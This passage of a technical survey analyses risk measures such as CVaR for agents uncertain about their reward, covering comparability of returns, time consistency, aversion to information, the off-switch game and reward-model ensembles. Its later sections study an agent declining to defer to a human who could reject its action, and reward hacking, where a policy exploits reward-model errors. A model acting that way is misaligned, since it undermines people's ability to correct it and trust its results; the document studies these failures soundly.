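Blier-Wong and colleagues derive that mixture from axioms. They imagine two institutions that must take on two losses, with a fair coin deciding who gets which. Their new axiom, *fair-coin compensation*, assumes that a suitable side payment, which depends only on the coin, can remove the extra risk the coin creates. The risk measures that satisfy this axiom, a standard form of risk aversion, normalisation, monotonicity and positive homogeneity are exactly the mixtures of the mean and CVaR. An average of CVaRs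 at two tail fractions below 1 violates the new axiom because the two CVaRs would need different side payments. The argument is harder to apply to rewards, since side payments again require something like money.

### Checking forecasts when nobody sees the reward

Some statisticians want a risk measure that people can test against results. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, explain the property this requires, called elicitability. A quantity is *elicitable* if some penalty for wrong forecasts is lowest on average only when the forecast is the true value. Squared error is such a penalty for the mean. For VaR at a tail fraction of 0.05, the penalty can be 0.95 for each unit by which the return falls short of the forecast and 0.05 for each unit by which it exceeds the forecast. The best forecast is then the 5% quantile, at least when that quantile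 is unique.

No such penalty exists for CVaR alone. Suppose one policy always returns 0, and another returns −1 with probability 0.25 and +1 otherwise. At a tail fraction of 0.5, both have a CVaR of 0. If 0 is the best forecast for each policy, it must also be the best forecast when a fair coin decides which policy runs, because each forecast's average penalty is then the average of its penalties under the two policies. But the CVaR of the coin-flip mixture is −0.25.

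Fissler and Ziegel prove that a suitable penalty exists for VaR and CVaR together, under mild conditions. The same is true of spectral measures whose spectrum has finitely many steps, if the forecaster also reports the right quantiles. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that we can then compare only joint forecasts, not forecasts of CVaR alone. *Expectiles*, which minimise a squared error that weights shortfalls and excesses differently, can be both coherent and elicitable, though the thesis still finds CVaR and the other spectral measures more satisfying overall.

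Banks can use such penalties because they observe their profit or loss every day. Over 1,000 days, about 10 results should fall below a correct VaR with a tail fraction of 0.01. In reward learning, the designer usually can't observe the true return J(π, R). Even if they could, they would have only one result for a given posterior, which is hardly enough to test a claim about the worst 5%.

Designers can test the method on simulated tasks. They draw a true reward, generate demonstrations, compute the posterior, and check how often the true return falls below the forecast. Brown and Niekum tested their VaR bounds roughly this way. Such tests can expose a faulty algorithm, but they assume a model of the demonstrator, and a real person may behave differently. Designers can also check whether the posterior predicts human comparisons held out of training. This tests the model of human choice, but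 it reveals little about lava if none of the comparisons includes lava.

In both kinds of test, the designer has the whole posterior and can score all of it, for example by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Elicitability matters most when a forecaster reports only one number, so it is a weak reason to prefer VaR for rewards.

### How bank regulation moved from VaR to CVaR

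Bank regulation is the one institutional precedent for replacing one of these measures with another. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, confirmed in 2016 that expected shortfall, its name for CVaR, would replace VaR as the standard measure of market risk. Wang and Zitikis report that the tail fraction changed from 0.01 for VaR to 0.025 for expected shortfall. For a bell curve, the two measures at these tail fractions are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations below the mean, so the change matters mainly when large losses are more common than a bell curve implies.

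The Committee said it wanted "a more prudent capture of 'tail risk'". Rau-Bredow also connects the decision with VaR's failure of subadditivity, which academics, practitioners and regulators had come to see as a serious defect. Both objections apply to an agent that is uncertain about its reward. The precedent gives less support to a particular tail fraction, because the Committee was setting capital requirements for monetary losses, and banks can check their models against daily results.

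The new rules have been slow to take effect. In May, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that the American proposal still had no implementation deadline. A week later, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the European Union would start work later in the year on permanent changes to its version of the market-risk rules, to keep its banks on an equal footing with American ones.

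## Whether returns under different reward hypotheses can be compared

Translation invariance and positive homogeneity concern changes that affect every reward hypothesis equally. Evidence about behaviour or preferences also allows the returns under a single hypothesis to be shifted or rescaled. If a designer adds 10 to every policy's return under one hypothesis, the policies keep the same order under it, so no choice a person makes could be evidence against the change. The zero and unit of each hypothesis are therefore partly conventions. It isn't obvious, then, that a return of −40 under one hypothesis can be meaningfully compared with a return of 50 under another, as most risk measures require.

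### What the evidence leaves open

The zero point of the return scale is not fixed, because the reward can undergo a change called *potential shaping*. This change assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run, the discounted additions cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), so every policy's return from s₀ shifts by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited demonstrations from someone who chooses actions by the usual exponential rule cannot rule out such a change.

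The unit can be undetermined too, even when the demonstrator doesn't behave optimally. If people choose noisily, doubling the rewards and halving β, their assumed reliability, predicts the same choices. If β is known, noisy comparisons determine the unit, because people's error rate shows how far apart two options are. But Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Choices between gambles, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses, determine neither the zero nor the unit.

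A posterior contains definite numbers, but some of them come from the prior or from how the designer coded the features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Adding a constant to each feature leaves their posterior over the weights unchanged but shifts the returns by an amount that depends on the weights.

### Two policies and two hypotheses

Suppose two reward hypotheses are equally likely. Policy A returns 10 under the first and 0 under the second, while policy B returns 4 under both. The table shows each policy's average return and its CVaR over the worse half of cases, before and after two changes to the second hypothesis. Neither change affects which policy is better under that hypothesis.

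| Version | Returns of A | Returns of B | Average of A and B | CVaR of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 0 | 4, 4 | 5 and 4 | 0 and 4 |
| Second hypothesis plus 10 | 10, 10 | 4, 14 | 10 and 9 | 10 and 4 |
| Second hypothesis times 3 | 10, 0 | 4, 12 | 5 and 8 | 0 and 4 |

B has the higher CVaR at first, but A does after the addition. A has the higher average both times, because the addition raises both averages by 5, but tripling the second hypothesis's returns gives B the higher average. CVaR can depend on the unit as well. If we divide the second hypothesis's returns in the middle row by 4, A's CVaR is 2.5 and B's is 3.5, so B is again the better choice under CVaR. Expected reward and tail measures therefore both need a common unit, and tail measures also need a common zero.

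This problem doesn't appear in the crossing example because the detour is worth 0 under every hypothesis, which gives the returns a common zero. Suppose we subtract 1,000 from both returns under the +50 hypothesis. Crossing is still better than the detour by 50 under that hypothesis, and nothing changes under the others. But the worst 10% of cases now fall entirely under the +50 hypothesis. CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.10 is −950 for crossing and −1,000 for the detour, so the cautious agent crosses.

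### The same problem in welfare economics

Economists face this difficulty when they combine the utilities of different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes how Amartya Sen extended Kenneth Arrow's work on combining preferences by asking which comparisons between people are meaningful. We can compare levels (Ann is better off than Bob) or units (Ann gains twice as much as Bob loses). Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds if we can measure the strength of each person's preferences but can't make any comparisons between people. Any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions then makes one person a dictator.

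In an analogy with Arrow's theorem, reward hypotheses replace people and policies replace social outcomes, so a dictator is a single hypothesis that determines every choice. Planning for the most probable reward makes that hypothesis a dictator. The analogy is imperfect because Arrow's theorem allows any pattern of utilities, whereas the return of a randomised policy must be an average of the returns of the policies it mixes.

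Allowing some comparisons makes better rules possible. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, assume that utilities share a unit but that each person's zero is arbitrary. Adding up utilities, the utilitarian rule, is then the only rule that satisfies a strong Pareto condition, Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives and equal treatment of people. If only utility levels are comparable, a similar set of axioms leads to *leximin*, which favours the worst-off person and breaks ties by the next worst-off.

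| Changes that must not affect the choice | Rule for people | Rules for reward hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| A separate constant for each, and one common multiplier | Utilitarianism | Expected reward |
| One increasing function applied to all | Leximin | Worst case, VaR |
| One common constant and one common multiplier | Either | Any of these, CVaR and other spectral measures |

We can treat hypotheses equally even when their probabilities differ, by splitting them into copies that are all equally likely. The crossing example would need 20 copies, eight of them for the +50 hypothesis.

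d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted their utilitarian theorem from decision theory, where Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, had studied rules for choosing under uncertainty. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) list one relevant axiom as *bonus invariance*: adding a constant to every option's payoff in one state of the world should not change the choice. The worst-case rule violates it, as does CVaR.

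Violating bonus invariance can be reasonable when the returns are money. A person who will receive $10,000 if it rains is better off in the rain, and may sensibly worry more about sunshine. But adding 10 to every return under a reward hypothesis makes nobody better off. A defender of tail measures therefore has to show that a return of zero is meaningful, for example that it marks the point at which people are harmed.

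### Where a common scale could come from

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define a common unit as a change to the world that raises everyone's utility by the same amount, whatever the starting point. An extra dollar is such a unit if everyone values it equally, no matter how wealthy they are. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies on these comparisons and accepts Arrow's other axioms must add up the utilities. The unit fixes each utility only up to an additive constant, so it is enough to compare policies by expected reward but not by CVaR.

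Some reward posteriors contain a common unit. In the small grid that Bajgar and colleagues used, the agent knows the reward of every square but one. Any known square can serve as the unit, and any route that stays on known squares can serve as the zero, because its return is the same under every hypothesis. Returns can then be compared across hypotheses. When the whole reward is learned, the designer has to choose a scale. Caradonna and Raines find that several units may be available for the same preferences, and that sums computed with different units can rank outcomes differently.

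### Measuring from a reference policy

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the problem of where to set zero when they planned for the worst of several sampled rewards. If the designer shifts the features so that one of two actions is worth 0 under every hypothesis, a worst-case agent takes that action unless the other is better under every hypothesis. The same happens with CVaR in the A/B example. Subtracting B's returns from both actions leaves A with 6 and −4 and B with 0 and 0, so B has the higher CVaR. Subtracting A's returns instead leaves A with 0 and 0 and B with −6 and 4, so A has the higher CVaR.

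They compared three reference points:

- **The starting state:** its features count as zero, so the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain.
- **Behaviour in training:** the average features from the training environment count as zero, so the robot tends to repeat what it would have done there.
- **All possible routes:** the robot subtracts the log of the summed exponentials of all routes' returns, which favours routes that compare well with the alternatives under every hypothesis.

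Training behaviour worked best as the reference point in a preliminary test in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Using a reference point assumes that it is equally good under every hypothesis. That may be true of a lawn robot standing still, but a car that stops on a motorway is in danger.

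BROIL has a version that uses the demonstrator as the reference. Its *baseline regret objective* replaces J(π, R) with

J(π, R) − J(π_E, R)

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy, which Brown and colleagues estimate in practice from the average features of the demonstrations. Any constant added to a hypothesis cancels out. At λ = 1 the subtraction has no effect, because it lowers every policy's average by the same amount.

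On the grid of red and white cells, subtracting the demonstrator's return kept the CVaR agent off red altogether. A high penalty for white cells also lowers the demonstrator's return, so it largely cancels. A high penalty for red cells does not cancel, because the demonstrator never entered one. As λ rose, the baseline version became more likely to take the shortcut. Each version had the better tail by its own measure, so the experiment doesn't show which is safer.

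The reference policy's faults carry over to the agent. Suppose the reference policy is an old controller that always makes the crossing. Crossing now scores 0 under every hypothesis. The detour scores +500, +40, 0, −40 and −50, and its CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.10 is −50. The cautious agent crosses, although its beliefs about the danger have not changed, because risk is now measured as the risk of doing worse than the old controller.

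### Centring an ensemble's scores

The zero point is also a problem for reward models trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The usual likelihood depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so each model in an ensemble can have a different arbitrary constant added to all its scores for a given prompt. Taking the lowest score across the ensemble then mixes real disagreement with differences in these constants.

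A designer can remove the constants by subtracting each model's average score over a sample of answers to the prompt. If A and B in the table are two answers and the hypotheses are two reward models, the averages are 7 and 2. After the subtraction, A scores 3 and −2 and B scores −3 and 2, so A has the higher minimum whatever constants the models had added.

Centring assumes that the average sampled answer is equally good under every model, so the result depends on which answers are sampled. If the designer adds a third answer that originally scored 0 under both models, the averages fall to 4.67 and 1.33. The lowest centred score is now −1.33 for A and −0.67 for B, so the preference switches to B because of an answer that nobody would choose. Centring also doesn't put the models' scores in the same units. Models trained with the same β share a unit in principle, but only to the extent that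 the assumed noise matches the noise in people's comparisons.

### Regret against the best policy

A different approach compares each policy with the best one available under the same hypothesis. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, choose the policy that minimises

max over r in 𝓡 of [ max over π′ of J(π′, r) − J(π, r) ]

In the original A/B example, the best returns under the two hypotheses are 10 and 4. A's regrets are 0 and 4, and B's are 6 and 0, so a minimax-regret agent that can't randomise picks A. Adding 10 to every return under the second hypothesis leaves the regrets unchanged. Tripling the original returns under that hypothesis instead raises A's larger regret to 12, and the agent switches to B. Like expected reward, *minimax regret* therefore needs a common unit but no common zero.

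It also assumes that the best available policy is the right standard, so the choice depends on which other policies are available. Suppose a third policy returns 0 under the first hypothesis and 7 under the second. The largest regrets are then 7 for A, 6 for B and 10 for the third policy, so the agent switches from A to B.

With a finite list of hypotheses, the computation is manageable. It requires solving one planning problem for each hypothesis to find its best return, then one linear program. Regan and Boutilier address the harder case in which each reward can lie anywhere between two bounds. Their method finds a good policy against a short list of rewards and rival policies, searches for the reward and rival that give that policy its largest regret, adds them to the list and repeats. The search needs an integer variable for every state and action, so exact solutions are practical only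 for small problems. An approximation without the integer restriction had an average error well under 10%.

The benefit shows up when the agent can ask questions. In tests on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the agent asked whether a particular reward was at least some number, focusing on rewards that mattered to its current policy or the strongest competing policy. It needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy. At that point, 68% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the bounds, remained, so most of the uncertainty had no bearing on which policy to choose. Policies that maximised the lowest return had much higher true regret during questioning.

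However, these experiments rely on an assumed reward scale. A question such as "Is this reward at least 5?" can be answered only once the scale's zero and unit are fixed. Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing such questions as a choice between an outcome and a gamble, which works if the gamble's prizes have agreed values.

### Normalising the unit

Designers often fix the unit by rescaling each hypothesis. Brown and Niekum require the absolute weights to add up to 1, which assumes that the features matter equally in total whatever the true reward is. Suppose one hypothesis gives +1 for reaching the target and −999 for lava, and another gives +1 and −1. They agree about the target but differ by a factor of 999 about lava. After rescaling, the weights are +0.001 and −0.999 under the first and +0.5 and −0.5 under the second, so the hypotheses differ by a factor of 500 about the target and only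 about two about lava. The result also depends on the units used for the features, since recording a distance in metres instead of kilometres changes its weight.

*Relative utilitarianism*, which Caradonna and Raines treat as one choice of common unit, avoids that dependence by giving every person's utility the same range. Applied to rewards, it scores the worst available policy 0 and the best 1 under each hypothesis. This assumes that the stakes are the same under every hypothesis. With only two options, the crossing and the detour, the −500 hypothesis counts no more than the −40 one. Crossing is better with probability 0.7 and worse with probability 0.1, so its expected score is much higher.

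Leaving the units alone can let a hypothesis with a large unit dominate the average. Multiplying the returns under the −40 hypothesis by 10 lowers the average for crossing from +5 to −13. Philosophers who study uncertainty between moral theories use the term *fanaticism* for a similar problem, in which an improbable theory with enormous stakes determines the choice. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) assumes that all the theories share one numerical scale with a common zero. This assumption allows every kind of comparison, but someone still has to justify the scale.

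Where possible, it seems better to define the unit by something whose value is fairly certain, such as a minute of delay or a dollar of damage. The designer then only has to defend the claim that this value is the same under every hypothesis, and people can discuss that claim without knowing anything about reward weights.

### Voting between hypotheses

Voting doesn't require numerical comparisons of returns across hypotheses. Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies the idea to agents that are unsure which moral theory is right. In the simplest version for rewards, each hypothesis gets a vote in proportion to its probability, and the vote goes to whichever of two policies has the higher return under that hypothesis. The result therefore doesn't depend on the zero or unit of any hypothesis's return scale.

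Under voting, the size of a loss doesn't affect the result either. In the crossing example, the vote is 0.7 to 0.1 in favour of crossing, with the hypothesis that values both options at 0 abstaining, and it would be the same if the worst return were −5,000,000. Methods that divide a hypothesis's voting power unevenly across decisions can reflect how much each decision matters under that hypothesis, but they assume that every hypothesis should have a fixed total influence.

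Majority voting can also produce cycles. If three equally likely hypotheses rank policies A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Scoring policies by their rank avoids cycles, but then adding or removing a policy can change the order of the others, as it can with minimax regret.

If a designer has no idea how to compare returns under different reward hypotheses, a vote among the hypotheses may be the best option. But anyone who objects that the vote ignores a disaster is already comparing a loss under one hypothesis with a gain under another. They could use that judgement to set a rough common unit instead of relying on a vote.

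## Judging each step or the whole policy, and what happens when the agent learns

Even if returns under different hypotheses share a scale, the designer must decide what to apply the risk measure to. The objective ρ(J(π, R)) applies it to a policy's whole return. Many systems instead apply it to each step or each response, which can lead to the opposite choice of policy.

Suppose a chatbot will receive two prompts, and two reward hypotheses are plausible. For each prompt, the chatbot can give a safe answer, worth 0, or a bold one.

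| Answer | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold answer to prompt A | +10 | −5 | −5 |
| Bold answer to prompt B | −5 | +10 | −5 |
| Average of the two bold answers | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

An agent that applies the worst-case rule to each answer gives two safe answers, while one that applies it to the whole policy gives two bold answers, which average +2.5 under either hypothesis.

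The agent that judges each answer separately guards against both bold answers being bad, which cannot happen under either hypothesis. If higher scores are better, any coherent measure of returns gives a whole policy a score at least as high as the sum of its parts' scores. Scoring the parts separately can therefore make the agent more cautious but never less. It adds no caution under a spectral measure if the same hypotheses are bad for every part, and it never adds any under expected reward.

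Scoring each answer separately can still be reasonable. Under either hypothesis, one of the two bold answers loses 5. If the answers go to different people, one person's gain doesn't repair the harm to the other, and a designer may want to protect each of them. This argument is weaker when the parts being scored are steps along one robot's route.

### The lowest reward at each step

In Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared taking the lowest sampled reward for a whole route with taking it separately at each step. The step-by-step version is easier to plan with because the lowest rewards form an ordinary reward function. The researchers call this version more conservative, but it was also substantially more robust in a preliminary test.

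Their explanation is that they had only a small sample of rewards. Suppose a map has five unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward gives each terrain a negative weight half the time, independently. With ten samples, there is a 99.5% chance that every terrain has a negative weight in at least one sample, which is enough for the step-by-step version to penalize all five. The chance that at least one sample gives all five a negative weight is 27%. If this explanation is right, the extra caution made up for hypotheses that the sample missed, and a larger sample would narrow the gap. Their main measure of success, how often the robot entered lava, also doesn't count the good squares it avoided.

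Step-by-step scoring is also vulnerable to potential shaping. Suppose two hypotheses differ only by shaping. One gives rewards of 0 and 0 for the two steps of a route, and the other gives +5 and −5. Every policy has the same return under both, but adding up the lowest reward for each step gives the route a score of −5, so the agent may avoid it.

The usual rules for reward model ensembles also score each answer separately, so they tend to be too cautious in the same way. PG-BROIL avoids this by scoring whole runs under each reward hypothesis before combining the scores.

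### Plans that the agent later rejects

Now suppose only one of the two prompts will arrive, and a fair coin decides which. Before the toss, the policy of answering boldly has an average return of +2.5 under either hypothesis. Once prompt A arrives, the bold answer's lowest return is −5, so an agent that recomputes gives the safe answer. It abandons its plan even though it has learned nothing about the reward.

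*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) calls a policy *time-consistent* if it is optimal at the start and at every later stage, given what has happened by then. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) describes a corresponding property of risk measures. If two prospects pay the same up to some date and one will look less risky from then on, it must also look less risky now.

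CVaR of the total return lacks this property. Suppose four equally likely hypotheses give an action a return of −1, 2, 2 or 10, and refusing is worth 0. At a tail fraction of 0.5, the action's CVaR is the average of −1 and 2, which is 0.5, so the agent takes the action.

Now suppose that before acting, the agent will learn whether the true hypothesis is one of the first two. If it is, the return is −1 or 2. The worse half of those cases returns −1, so the agent refuses. Otherwise the return is 2 or 10, and the agent accepts. The plan now yields 0, 0, 2 or 10, and its CVaR is 0.

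The agent changes its mind because it takes the worst half twice. Before the news, the worst half already consisted of the −1 and one of the 2s. After the bad news, only the −1 and a 2 remain, and the agent discards the 2.

An agent that commits in advance to accepting keeps its score of 0.5. It can do this by fixing the threshold t from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula at its original value of 2 and minimising the average shortfall below it. After the bad news, accepting falls short by 1.5 on average and refusing by 2, so the agent still accepts. BROIL commits in a similar way if the robot follows the computed policy to the end. But agents normally replan when new evidence arrives, so a designer who wants commitment has to build it in.

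Shapiro and Li point out that time consistency depends on how the agent measures risk at later stages. For a broad class of measures, they construct later measures that make a given policy time-consistent, provided no other policy is uniformly better. Because the construction starts from a given policy, it does not help the agent choose one.

### Nested measures

A *nested* measure makes the agent consistent by applying a one-step measure at every stage, working backwards from the last:

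ρ₁( r₁ + ρ₂( r₂ + ρ₃( r₃ + … ) ) )

Chow and Pavone explain that nesting coherent one-step measures always gives a time-consistent measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) adds that, under standard conditions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form.

The drawback is that caution can compound. In the four-hypothesis example, accepting regardless of the news has a CVaR of −1 after bad news and 2 after good news. Its nested CVaR is −1 instead of 0.5, because nesting takes the worst half of the worst half, which is the worst quarter.

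More stages can make the effect extreme. Take the absurd one-in-a-million hypothesis, under which the detour is worth −1,000 instead of 0. Suppose it is true only if six independent findings all come out badly, each with probability 0.1. The nested CVaR of the detour, with a tail fraction of 0.10, depends on how the findings arrive:

| Findings arrive in | Nested CVaR of the detour |
|---|---|
| One batch of six | −0.01 |
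| Two batches of three | −0.1 |
| Three batches of two | −1 |
| Six separate reports | −1,000 |

The agent's initial beliefs are the same in every row. CVaR's adversary can multiply a probability by ten at each stage, so six stages can turn a one-in-a-million chance into a certainty. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), a paper on financial trading, also notes that a nested objective's value depends on how often the trader rebalances, except in the entropic case. This dependence makes a nested score hard to explain to anyone who has to approve a policy. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) says that nested measures are typically hard to interpret, and that the main appeal of measuring the total return once is interpretability.

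Nested CVaR can be less cautious than CVaR of the total return. Suppose the agent is equally likely to learn that it faces a certain return of −1 or a gamble with a 10% chance of −10 and a 90% chance of +1. At a tail fraction of 0.5, CVaR of the total return is −1.9, but nested CVaR is −1.2. The worst half of the total return contains only −10s and −1s, whereas nested CVaR uses the worst half of the gamble alone, which includes some of the +1s.

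### Why the entropic measure is an exception

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that the entropic measure is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. They consider bounded returns, with fresh random information arriving at every stage. Their conditions, stated for returns, are:

- **Normalisation:** a certain return of 0 scores 0.
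- **Monotonicity and translation invariance:** these hold at every stage, and the constant that translation invariance allows can be any amount known by then.
- **Law invariance:** this is required only of the initial score.
- **Relevance:** a loss on any event with positive probability lowers the score.
- **Time consistency:** replacing a return with the score it will have later doesn't change its score now.

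The average and the worst case satisfy the conditions as limits of the entropic measure. Negative values of θ also satisfy them, but make the agent seek risk. If we also require positive homogeneity and concavity, only the average and the worst case remain. Therefore, no coherent measure between the two, including CVaR, can be both law-invariant and time-consistent.

Kupper and Schachermayer also prove a version that replaces translation invariance with strict monotonicity and some continuity conditions. Under these conditions, a time-consistent measure that depends only on the distribution of returns must rank them by the expected value of some increasing utility function, as in expected utility theory.

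In the four-hypothesis example, an entropic agent with θ = 1 also refuses after bad news, but it has planned to do so from the start. The table gives each agent's best score:

| Rule | Without the news | With the news |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Entropic, θ = 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

This exception holds only if the agent applies the entropic measure to all the uncertainty, whereas ρ(J(π, R)) averages over chance first. In the example where a coin decides which prompt arrives, suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely and θ = 1. Answering boldly scores 2.5 before the toss and about −4.3 afterwards, so even the entropic agent abandons its plan to answer boldly.

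RASR, the planning method from Hau and colleagues, avoids this by applying the same entropic measure to chance and to ignorance. Under RASR, answering boldly scores −4.3 both before and after the toss. The agent is consistent, but it is as averse to ordinary bad luck as to having the wrong objective. A designer who wants caution only about the reward has to accept some inconsistency or make the agent commit to a policy at the start.

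### Carrying the tail fraction forward

CVaR can also be made consistent by adjusting the tail fraction as news arrives. In the four-hypothesis example, the bad news leaves the agent with two cases that together make up the whole original tail. The right tail fraction is now 1, so the action scores its average of 0.5 and the agent accepts. In general, if news s has probability p_s,

CVaR_α = min over ζ of Σ ζ_s · CVaR_{αζ_s/p_s}( return after news s )

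where the weights ζ_s add up to 1 and no ζ_s exceeds p_s/α. A popular family of algorithms treats the current tail fraction as part of the agent's situation and uses this formula to plan backwards.

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the formula scores a fixed policy correctly but can fail when the agent uses it to choose one. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely starting states and a tail fraction of 0.5. The agent always gets 10 in one state, and in the other it can choose between 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

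Taking the gamble gives a CVaR of −14 and declining it gives 0, so the best achievable score is 0. The algorithm returns 4. A real policy must fix its action before the adversary chooses the weights ζ, but the algorithm picks the best action separately for each choice of weights. It therefore computes a minimum of maxima instead of a maximum of minima, and tracking the tail fraction more finely doesn't correct this.

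The result overturns claims of optimality in several papers. It also affects *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021), which extended the method to agents that learn how their environment behaves while acting in it. For EVaR, Hau and colleagues find that an earlier decomposition gives wrong scores even for a fixed policy. Their corrected version scores a fixed policy correctly but still fails when used to choose one.

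For VaR, a similar decomposition works for both tasks because it takes a maximum over the weights instead of a minimum, and the order of two maxima doesn't affect the result. Methods that track the reward accumulated so far also avoid this error, but they have to plan over a continuous range of totals. All these papers assume a known reward. But if we treat the starting state in the counterexample as information about the reward, the same error arises for an agent that learns about its reward before acting.

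### When the agent would rather not know

The CVaR agent in the four-hypothesis example scores 0.5 without the news and 0 with it, so it would give up almost 0.5 to avoid free, relevant information. An agent that maximises expected utility would not do this, because I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower its expected utility if it updates by Bayes' rule and the information leaves its options and utilities unchanged.

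The CVaR agent dislikes only some information. If it could learn which hypothesis is true, it would refuse only under the −1 hypothesis, giving returns of 0, 2, 2 and 10 and raising its CVaR to 1. Learning only whether the −1 hypothesis is true would also raise its CVaR to 1. The agent dislikes the question that groups the −1 with a 2, because a bad answer makes it give up an action that may well be fine.

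Agents that use a set of probability distributions can have the same problem. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) cites a result by Peter Wakker that preferences outside expected utility theory can make information unwelcome. Iskandar values information by the best plan the agent can commit to before receiving it. Ignoring the information is one such plan, so free information never has negative value on this definition. The harm arises when the agent cannot commit to a plan in advance.

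### Agents that should ask or defer

Aversion to information matters for the argument that uncertainty about the reward makes an AI system willing to let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell made this argument in 2017 using the *off-switch game*, in which a robot can take an action, do nothing, or propose the action and let a human approve or reject it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example in which an assistant called Rob may book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob defers, Alice approves with probability 0.6, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The general theorem is that an agent maximising expected utility never lowers its expected utility by deferring to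 a human who approves exactly the actions that are good for them.

Neth objects that AI agents might not value learning. The argument for deferring resembles Good's theorem, which fails for agents that follow Buchak's risk-weighted theory or use imprecise probabilities. Such agents give extra weight to the chance that evidence will mislead them. The theorem also fails for an agent that isn't certain it will update correctly, and exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. One reply is that designers should not build risk-sensitive agents. Neth considers this reasonable but notes that many people are sensitive to risk and may want their agents to be sensitive to it too.

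The objection is weaker in the original game. If Alice's decision is always right and final, deferring yields the better of the booking and 0 under every hypothesis. Any monotone measure then ranks deferring at least as high as the alternatives, so a CVaR agent defers too. Aversion to information becomes a problem when the human's answer is only evidence and the agent still makes the decision. If the agent in the four-hypothesis example could choose whether to ask which pair contains the truth, it would act without asking, and under the −1 hypothesis it would do harm that asking would have prevented.

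Neth's other objection is that Alice's answer may not reflect her preferences, because the channel is noisy, she deceives herself or she answers strategically. Suppose Rob thinks the booking's value could be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5, so Rob books without asking if her answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. He may still value hearing the answer, but would then ignore a rejection.

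Caution changes this result. The table extends Neth's example to CVaR, with an error rate of 2% and the errors treated as chance:

| Rule | Book | Defer | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 40 | 39.7 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.20 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.10 | −5 | −0.1 | 0 |

With a tail fraction of 0.20, Rob would rather defer to Alice than book at any error rate below 50%, because deferring removes most of the bad cases. With a tail fraction of 0.10, Rob does nothing instead of asking Alice, because even a small chance that she approves a bad booking counts against deferring.

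Neth argues that misleading signals are common enough that we cannot assume agents will rarely fail to defer, and that even a single failure could be irreversible. Whether Rob defers also depends on Rob's prior over Alice's preferences. The game was meant to spare designers from having to specify a reward correctly, but specifying the right prior may be just as hard.

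## Whether caution about the reward prevents reward hacking

Training a language model hard on a learned reward can lead to *reward hacking*, where the model scores highly without doing what the designer wanted. Most research on cautious rewards for language models aims to prevent this.

### Why disagreement might reveal errors

Training pushes a policy towards answers with high estimated rewards, and some of those estimates are high only because they are wrong. Separately trained reward models should make somewhat different errors, so their estimates for such answers should differ. If that difference lowers an answer's score, the policy gains less by exploiting one model's error.

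Suppose five equally weighted reward models score three answers. The last column subtracts half the variance of the scores from their mean.

| Answer | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.5 from each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overrated by one model | −1 | 8, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0.8 | −1 | −5.7 |
| Overrated by every model | −1 | 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

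The mean ranks the answer that only one model overrates above the plain answer, while the minimum and the variance rule rank the overrated answer last. But all three rules give their highest score to the answer that every model overrates, because the models' scores for it hardly differ. Caution can therefore prevent reward hacking only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

### Proxy scores and gold scores

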